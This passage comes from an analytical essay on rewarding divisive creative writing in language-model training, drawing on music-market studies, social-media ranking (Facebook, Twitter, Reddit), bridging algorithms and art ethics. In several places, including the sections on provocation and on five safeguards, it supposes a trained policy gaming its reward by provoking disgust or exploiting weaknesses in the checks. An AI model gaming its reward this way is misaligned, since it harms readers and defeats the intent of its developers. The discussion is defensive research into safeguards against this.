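Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. The same song could succeed in one world and fail in another depending on what the first listeners happened to download. Differences in taste between the worlds can't explain this, because every world drew its listeners at random from the same population.

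If readers can see earlier votes, a story's total partly reflects early luck, and a reward model trained on those votes will treat that luck as quality. The Reddit votes in LitBench may have this weakness, although its rule about which story came first removes one source of unfair advantage. Developers can avoid the problem by collecting judgments from readers who don't know what others chose.

Music Lab's main analysis uses only downloads, but participants also rated songs from one star ("I hate it") to five ("I love it"). Researchers could use these ratings to check whether the songs that divided listeners varied more in success across worlds.

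### The value of unexpected successes

When producers can't tell which works will succeed, releasing more of them is especially valuable. Suppose a record label has three songs that all listeners would rate 9, 6 and 3, and everyone plays only the best song available. If the label can tell the songs apart, it releases the 9 first, and the other two add nothing. If it can't and picks one at random, listeners get a 6 on average, so releasing all three raises their average enjoyment by 3 points.

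Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, estimated the size of this effect in recorded music. The number of new music products tripled between 2000 and 2008 as digital technology cut the cost of making and distributing them. They used sales of digital tracks in 17 countries to estimate how much each song appealed to listeners, then calculated what American consumers would have lost in 2011 if only a third of that year's new songs had come out.

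The answer depends on which third would have come out anyway:

| Songs released in any case | Gain to consumers from the other songs | Gain in overall welfare |
|---|---|---|
| The third that proved most appealing | $0.51 million | $6.20 million |
| The third that looked most promising in advance | $10.09 million | $71.72 million |

If labels could predict perfectly which songs would succeed, the extra songs would all have been less appealing than those already released. Because real forecasts are imperfect, some of the extra songs were hits that labels would otherwise have turned down, and the gain to consumers was nearly 20 times as large as it would have been with perfect foresight. The dollar amounts are small because the calculation removes only one year's less promising songs and leaves all the older music available.

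The ratio depends on how well record companies can predict success. The forecasts used information such as an artist's past sales, genre and label, and explained less than half of the variation in songs' appeal. If companies can predict success better than these forecasts did, the true ratio is lower. An earlier version of the study by Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated the ratio at more than fifteen.

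Their model of demand resembles a pooled Bradley-Terry model in that each song has a single average appeal in each country, and listeners' tastes vary around that average in the same way for every song. The model therefore can't distinguish a song that half of listeners adore and half detest from one that most people quite like. The study is good evidence for releasing more works whose appeal is hard to predict, but it doesn't show that any of those works should be divisive.

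### Why many attempts favor risk

Suppose a steady model writes stories with an average quality of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, while an erratic model writes stories with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Quality follows a bell curve on a scale with no upper limit, and all readers agree on the quality of each story. The steady model is better for a single story.

The best of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The erratic model's best story out of ten therefore has an expected quality of 5 + 1.54 × 2 = 8.1, and the steady model's has 6 + 1.54 = 7.5. The erratic model takes the lead at four drafts:

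| Drafts | Best draft's distance above the mean, in standard deviations | Steady model's best | Erratic model's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 6.85 | 6.69 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 7.03 | 7.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.54 | 8.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.51 | 10.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.24 | 11.48 |

Max@k training rewards a policy for behaving like the erratic model, even though no draft here divides its readers.

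Extra attempts are worth even more when outcomes have a heavy tail. Going from 10 to 20 drafts raises the erratic model's best score from 8.1 to 8.7, about 8%. If film revenue follows the Pareto curve that De Vany and Walls fitted, doubling an already large number of films raises the expected revenue of the biggest hit by about 44%.

This assumes that someone can recognize the best draft. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) lists this ability as one of four factors that determine how good a group's best idea will be, along with the number of ideas, their average quality and the variance in their quality. Girotra and colleagues argue that a company looking for a new product would prefer one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones to 100 good ones.

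In an experiment comparing two ways of organizing groups, 44 university students came up with 443 ideas for sports products and for products for student rooms. In one condition, they worked together in groups of four for 30 minutes. In the other, they worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. Separate panels rated the ideas from 1 to 10, with at least 20 ratings of each idea's business value and at least 44 of how likely people were to buy it.

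People who started alone produced about three times as many ideas. Their ideas also rated higher on average, by 0.25 points for business value and 0.35 for intent to buy, and their top five ideas were better. But there was no strong evidence that the two methods differed in variance, so the better top ideas don't show that variance helps.

The measure of variance may also combine differences between ideas with disagreement about a single idea. It is the squared difference between an idea's rating and the average for all the group's ideas. Girotra and colleagues generally analyze each judge's rating separately. If they did so here, a group whose ideas all divided the judges would seem to produce ideas of very uneven quality.

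The groups were poor at identifying their own best ideas. The correlation between their rankings and the panels' ratings was below 0.2. To see what this does to the earlier calculation, let *c* be the distance in the second column of the table and ρ the correlation between the selector's judgments and true quality. If ρ is the same for both models and the judgments also follow a bell curve, the expected quality of the chosen draft is

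$$m+\rho\,c\,s$$

where *m* and *s* are now the mean and standard deviation of a model's drafts. The erratic model is better only if ρ*c* is greater than 1. With ten drafts, this requires a correlation above 0.65. With a correlation of 0.2, the chosen story averages 5.6 from the erratic model and 6.3 from the steady one, and the erratic model would need about two million drafts to catch up. An independent panel may judge better than the people who had the ideas, but a developer should measure its accuracy before training a model to take risks.

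### A thousand drafts or one story

A film studio and a chatbot could therefore need different models. If the studio generates a thousand story ideas and its readers can find the best one, it should use the erratic model, which gives it an 11.5 instead of a 9.2. If the chatbot writes one story and shows it to one person, it should use the steady model, which gives that person a 6 instead of a 5.

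The studio's strategy also requires failures to be cheap. In Aguiar and Waldfogel's model, the number of new songs tripled only because the cost of releasing one fell by a factor of roughly 100, from about $1,800 to $19. A language model can write a thousand drafts for very little money, but people still have to judge them. As calculated earlier, a story like Shock needs 19 ratings for a 95% chance that at least one comes from an admirer, so a thousand drafts would need 19,000 ratings.

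A studio could reduce this cost by using a reward model to narrow the thousand drafts to 50, leaving 950 ratings to collect. This works well if the reward model measures quality that all readers agree on. But a pooled model scores Split below Safe, so it could eliminate most of the divisive drafts before anyone read them.

The gains must also grow with the size of the success. Millions of people can watch the same film, so the profits from a hit can pay for many failures. A story written for one person has no such market. If a chatbot gives someone a new story every night for ten nights, with no choice among drafts, the total quality is 60 from the steady model and 50 from the erratic one. The erratic model would be better only if a rare excellent story were worth much more to that person than its score suggests.

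A chatbot can imitate the studio by writing several drafts and showing only the best. To handle project uncertainty, it needs a good judge of the quality that readers agree on. For a divisive story, it also needs to know something about the reader. With that knowledge, it can give each reader whichever of Safe and Split they prefer, which raises the average rating from 6.4 to 7.6.

Developers could therefore encourage variety while a model is drafting and still use average preferences, or the user's own taste, to decide what to show. Training a model to take risks in its final output makes sense only when the user will choose among several outputs, for example by asking for four versions and keeping one.

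### One champion on a committee

Venture capital firms face a problem similar to the studio's, because many startups fail and a few make very large profits. In *Catching Outliers* (2021), Malenko, Nanda and colleagues report that major firms have let a single enthusiastic partner approve an early investment, but used a more conventional majority vote for later ones. The single-partner rule protects unusual proposals that most of the committee would reject.

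In the invented example, suppose a committee of five randomly chosen readers decides which stories to publish, and each votes for any story he or she would rate 8 or higher. The chance of approval depends on the number of votes required:

| Votes required | Safe | Split | Shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0% | 92% | 56% |
| Three of five | 0% | 32% | 3% |

One drawback is that Safe is never approved, although no reader dislikes it. A publisher that also wanted dependable stories would need another way to approve them.

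A bigger problem is that a single mistaken vote can approve a bad story. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts are like Split and everyone would give the other 950 a 1, but each reader has a 5% chance of voting for a bad draft by mistake. If one vote is enough, a committee of five approves about 46 of the good drafts and 215 of the bad ones. Adding members makes this worse, raising a bad draft's chance of approval from 23% with five members to 64% with 20. Under majority voting, a larger committee makes fewer mistakes of this kind.

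A second reading would remove most of these errors. If each champion has to reread the story and confirm the vote, and mistakes are independent, the number of bad drafts that get through falls from 215 to about 12. This doesn't help when a champion has a private reason to support a project, such as friendship with its author. Limiting how many projects each person may champion would at least make people save their votes for the ones they care about most.

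Partners in a venture capital firm disagree about whether a company will succeed, and events will eventually settle the question. A partner who champions the company is valuable if they have noticed something the others missed. Readers of Split may still disagree after everyone has finished it, and none of them has to be wrong. A champion's vote then shows that at least one person admires the story, which is useful to a publisher that can find more people with the same taste. But if a chatbot sends the story to strangers, 60 in 100 will still rate it 4.

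## Provocation and shock when strong reactions are rewarded

A publisher that relies on champions needs someone to admire the story, but an objective that rewards variance can be met without admirers, because hostile ratings widen the spread just as enthusiastic ones do. Suppose all 100 readers rate Safe a 6, and a policy can revise it in a way that changes the minds of 40 of them. If those 40 love the new version and give it a 10, the variance rises from 0 to 3.84. If it disgusts them and they give it a 1, the variance rises to 6. Disgust adds more variance because a 6 is farther from the bottom of the scale than from the top.

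Disgust is probably also easier to produce than love. A single gratuitous scene might put off 40 readers, while few writers can make 40 readers love a story. If attempts to win readers over work one time in ten and attempts to disgust them always work, the expected gain in variance is 0.38 for the first and 6 for the second, so training would push the policy toward disgust.

Adding the spread to the mean (*m* + λ*s*) weakens this incentive, because low ratings also reduce the mean. At λ = 0.5, disgusting the 40 readers lowers the score from 6 to 5.2. Above λ = 0.82, it raises the score, which reaches 7.7 at λ = 1.5.

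No published experiment appears to have trained a creative model on the variance of its ratings, so it is unknown how far such a model would go toward provocation and shock. The nearest evidence comes from social media, where companies have ranked posts by how strongly people react to them.

### Facebook's points for reactions

In early 2018, Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions". Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes the point system using internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a "significant" comment 30. A comment could qualify as significant by containing at least five different words or symbols. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the people interacting were. Before that adjustment, ten significant comments denouncing a post were worth 300 points, three times as much as 100 likes.

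Critics of Facebook often single out the "angry" emoji reaction. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" earned the same five points, so Facebook did not set out to favor anger. The correction is fair, but equal weighting also makes the case more like a variance objective, which rewards strong reactions of every kind. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

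Publishers and political parties noticed the incentive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook in 2018 that divisive posts were spreading while videos and articles about animals or self-care spread poorly. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. A Polish party's social media team estimated that Facebook's new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

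These accounts are the closest parallel to training a policy against a reward model, because the writers changed what they produced to suit the score. But they are self-reports from people with a reason to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, and a political party may prefer to say that an algorithm forced it to campaign negatively.

Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions in stages. Techdirt reports that the company cut the weight of "angry" to four likes in 2018, began demoting posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions in 2019, and cut the weight to zero by the end of 2020. "Love" and "sad" ended up at two likes each, and "haha" and "wow" at one and a half. The choice of zero was partly about public relations. In a document that Metz quotes, staff asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend.

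After the change, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were as active as before, so the company appears to have gained little from rewarding anger. The change to the angry emoji may not account for all of the improvement, because Facebook had planned other changes for about the same time, such as ignoring single-character comments.

### Twitter's ranking and what users wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter users' ranked feeds with what the same users would have seen without the ranking, a comparison missing from Facebook's documents. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants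 then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without seeing which came from the algorithm.

Twitter's algorithm chose tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger or engage in some other way. The table shows, in standard deviations, how its selection differed from the chronological one.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
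| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. Earlier tests at Twitter found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

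Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated, and it began with the tweets the user wanted to see. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's timeline.

This analysis was exploratory, and with only 20 tweets per person, there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. It still matters for objectives that rely on admirers, because it suggests that people can sincerely want to see hostility as long as it is aimed at someone else. Much of this hostility disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of those without it.

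### Reddit's search for split votes

Reddit lets users sort posts by "controversial", which looks for disagreement on purpose. In the code that Reddit has published, a post with *u* upvotes and *d* downvotes scores

$$C=(u+d)^{\min(u,d)/\max(u,d)}$$

and scores 0 if it has no votes of one kind. With 100 votes, an even split scores 100, a 60 to 40 split 21.5 and an 85 to 15 split 2.3. A larger argument can make up for a less even one, since 1,000 votes split 60 to 40 also score 100.

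Suppose readers upvote stories they would rate 6 or higher and downvote the rest. Split then scores 21.5, Shock 2.3 and Safe 0. Unlike variance, the formula ranks Split first, because a downvote from a mildly disappointed reader counts as much as one from a disgusted reader. But the formula also treats upvotes and downvotes symmetrically, so a story that 60 readers like and 40 dislike gets the same score as Split. A writer could raise Safe's score from 0 to 100 by offending half the readers.

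The formula does limited harm as a sorting option because users choose it when they want to see an argument. Reddit's "hot" order instead uses net upvotes (upvotes minus downvotes) and favors recent posts, according to mitodl's *Sorting*, a programmers' guide to the site's sorting rules. To stay above a newer post, an older one needs ten times as many net upvotes for every 12.5 hours between them. Split, with 20 more downvotes than upvotes, would do badly in this order.

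### From feeds to stories and pictures

The lesson that carries over best is that scoring hostile reactions as success encourages people to provoke them. A generative model might adapt faster than a political party because training can test thousands of drafts against the score and the model has no reputation to protect.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Political posts can draw on existing hostility between parties, and each angry comment can bring in more people to argue. An annotator who reads an assigned story alone cannot start an argument that makes the story more visible. Most rating-based objectives also penalize hostile reactions, since a hostile rating lowers the mean, whereas Facebook's system added 30 points for a hostile comment.

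Emotional reactions also mean different things in art than in a news feed. Less sadness may improve a feed but would ruin a tragedy, and a horror film that frightens nobody has failed. Laughter is ambiguous too. Metz reports that people in Myanmar found "haha" reactions to serious posts insulting, whereas fans of *Plan 9* laugh at the film because they love it. A developer who gave angry, sad or frightened reactions a weight of zero would stop rewarding provocation, but would also stop rewarding tragedies and horror films for moving their audiences.

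### Bridging-based ranking

The opposite approach, bridging-based ranking, rewards content valued by people who usually disagree with each other. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) illustrates it with posts seen by supporters of two parties. The post that both groups like ranks first, and the most divisive post ranks last. Ovadya and Thorburn caution that the illustration is simplified. They want to increase trust and understanding between groups, but reject the idea that everyone should believe the same things.

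*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested a version of this on X, Facebook and Reddit. A language model rated how valuable each political or social post would be to an average Republican and to an average Democrat. The ranker then replaced the political posts in a user's feed with posts that scored at least 3 for both groups. The researchers did not systematically validate the model's ratings, so some of these posts may not have been valuable to both groups.

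When bridging is applied to fiction, the result depends on how developers define the groups. Suppose a story's score is its average rating in whichever group likes it less. If the groups are Split's admirers and its critics, Split scores 4 and loses to Safe, which scores 6. If the groups are instead Republicans and Democrats, and 40% of each love Split, it averages 6.4 in both groups and beats Safe. Bridging between political parties could therefore discourage partisan provocation without penalizing stories that divide readers by taste.

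Other systems find the groups automatically. *Birdwatch* (2022) describes the program, since renamed Community Notes, in which Twitter users write and rate notes on misleading tweets. Its algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings and favors notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. In surveys, the notes it chose had broader political appeal than those chosen by a simpler algorithm. A version for fiction might divide readers mainly into those who like experimental writing and those who don't, and it would then mark down nearly every experimental story.

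Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, found a related problem in a dataset of 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple form of bridging could raise the quality of the top-ranked websites, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. They suggest taking the topic into account when ranking across many topics. The study did not cover art, but the same remedy might help there, for example by comparing horror stories only with other horror stories.

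Agreement between opposing groups is good evidence that a correction to a false claim is useful, but it isn't a reasonable requirement for a cult novel, because admirers can enjoy the book without persuading anyone else.

### Five safeguards

Developers who want to reward devotion without rewarding provocation could change the score or collect more information from readers. Each of the following measures would stop some provocation, but a policy trained against it could learn to exploit its weaknesses.

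**Counting only the upper tail.** An upper-tail average neither rewards nor penalizes hatred. Suppose 40 readers rate a story 9 and 60 rate it 6, and adding an insult aimed at the 60 changes those ratings to 10 and 1. The average of the top 40% rises from 9 to 10, although the mean falls from 7.2 to 4.6. Twitter users' tolerance for attacks on their opponents suggests that such an insult could raise the 40 readers' ratings. Some readers may also give a 10 to support a cause, as one reviewer of *Ghostbusters* did.

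A developer could set a floor under the lower ratings by rejecting any story that more than 10% of readers rate 1 or 2. Split would pass and Shock would fail. The policy could still offend readers as long as they gave a 3, and 11 hostile readers in 100 could block any story by giving it a 1. The floor also has to be a firm limit rather than a penalty on the score. Nieman Lab reports that Facebook halved the scores of posts it considered harmful, but a few had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top of users' feeds. *Peeping Tom* appalled its first reviewers, so a floor based on their opinions would have excluded it.

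If the thrill of a shocking story fades within a month while love of a good one lasts, asking readers to rate both again after a month would separate them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by Arvind Narayanan, explains why companies seldom wait for long-term results. They can easily measure whether a change brings users back the next day, but a six-month test is usually too slow. When Facebook ran a long test, it found that extra notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year.

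A policy could exploit delayed ratings by writing images that are hard to forget, since readers can remember a story because it disgusted them. Dropouts would also distort the results. If all 40 of Split's admirers answered the second survey but only 20 of its 60 critics did, its mean rating would appear to rise from 6.4 to 8 even if nobody had changed their mind. Developers would need to pay readers to return whether or not they liked the story, and ask them whether they had reread it or wanted more like it.

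A rating scheme could require readers who give a 10 to name a passage and explain what is good about it. This would catch careless ratings and some protest votes. Facebook's five-word minimum shows that length is a poor test, because angry people also write long comments. A policy might learn to include obvious symbols and quotable lines that are easy to praise, and annotators could ask a chatbot to write their explanations. The rule would also undervalue stories whose admirers can't say why they love them.

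**Comparing with a plainly shocking version.** Someone other than the policy could rewrite each story, keeping its shocking events but removing whatever else seems to give it value, such as style or characterization. Similar groups of readers would rate the original and the plain version. If Shock's admirers gave the original a 10 and the plain version a 9, only one point would depend on anything besides the shock. If Split's admirers gave the plain version of their story a 5, the difference would be five points.

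This comparison is the most direct of the five tests, but it is expensive and depends on the person who writes the plain version, since a bad rewrite makes any original look good. The policy could exploit this by learning to write scenes that read badly when rewritten, even if the originals are no better. A second comparison, with a version that leaves out the shocking events, would show whether they contribute anything. For some works they contribute a great deal, which complicates any attempt to subtract them.

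### When transgression is part of the value

Philosophers disagree about whether a work's immorality can make it better art. Berys Gaut's *The Ethical Criticism of Art* (1998) defends ethicism, the view that a work is aesthetically worse to the extent that it shows ethically bad attitudes. His main argument is that works invite responses, such as amusement or admiration, and that we have reason not to respond as invited if the response would be unethical. A comedy that invites us to laugh at cruelty therefore partly fails at what it sets out to do.

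Matthew Kieran takes the opposing side in *Forbidden Knowledge* (2003). He argues that a morally defective perspective can make a work more valuable if we learn something by adopting it in imagination. A gangster film, for example, might lead viewers to enjoy the gangsters' contempt for ordinary people and so understand why such a life attracts anyone. A version that condemned the gangsters throughout might be morally safer but teach less. A defender of ethicism can reply that the film is good because of the insight, and that the attitude is still a flaw even if the insight depends on it.

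The dispute supports a filter for shock less than it might seem to. Gaut objects to the attitudes a work expresses, and a novel can describe terrible acts without approving of them. He also allows that a work with ethical flaws can be excellent overall. The narrator of *Lolita* is a child abuser, and much of the novel's effect depends on how charming he can be. A program that searched for disturbing subjects would probably flag the novel without being able to identify its attitude toward him.

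Kieran's argument also doesn't justify rewarding shock for its own sake. It protects a transgressive work only when the transgression helps the audience understand something. Low ratings from 85 readers aren't evidence that it does, and high ratings from 15 are evidence only if those readers can explain what they got from the story.

Developers could avoid part of the problem by treating requested and unrequested disturbing fiction differently. A floor on low ratings makes sense when someone asks a chatbot only for something to read. When someone asks for disturbing fiction, the floor could use ratings from other people who made the same request. This would protect more transgressive work, but those readers would be a self-selected group, and a policy could still learn to give them the easiest kind of shock they would accept.
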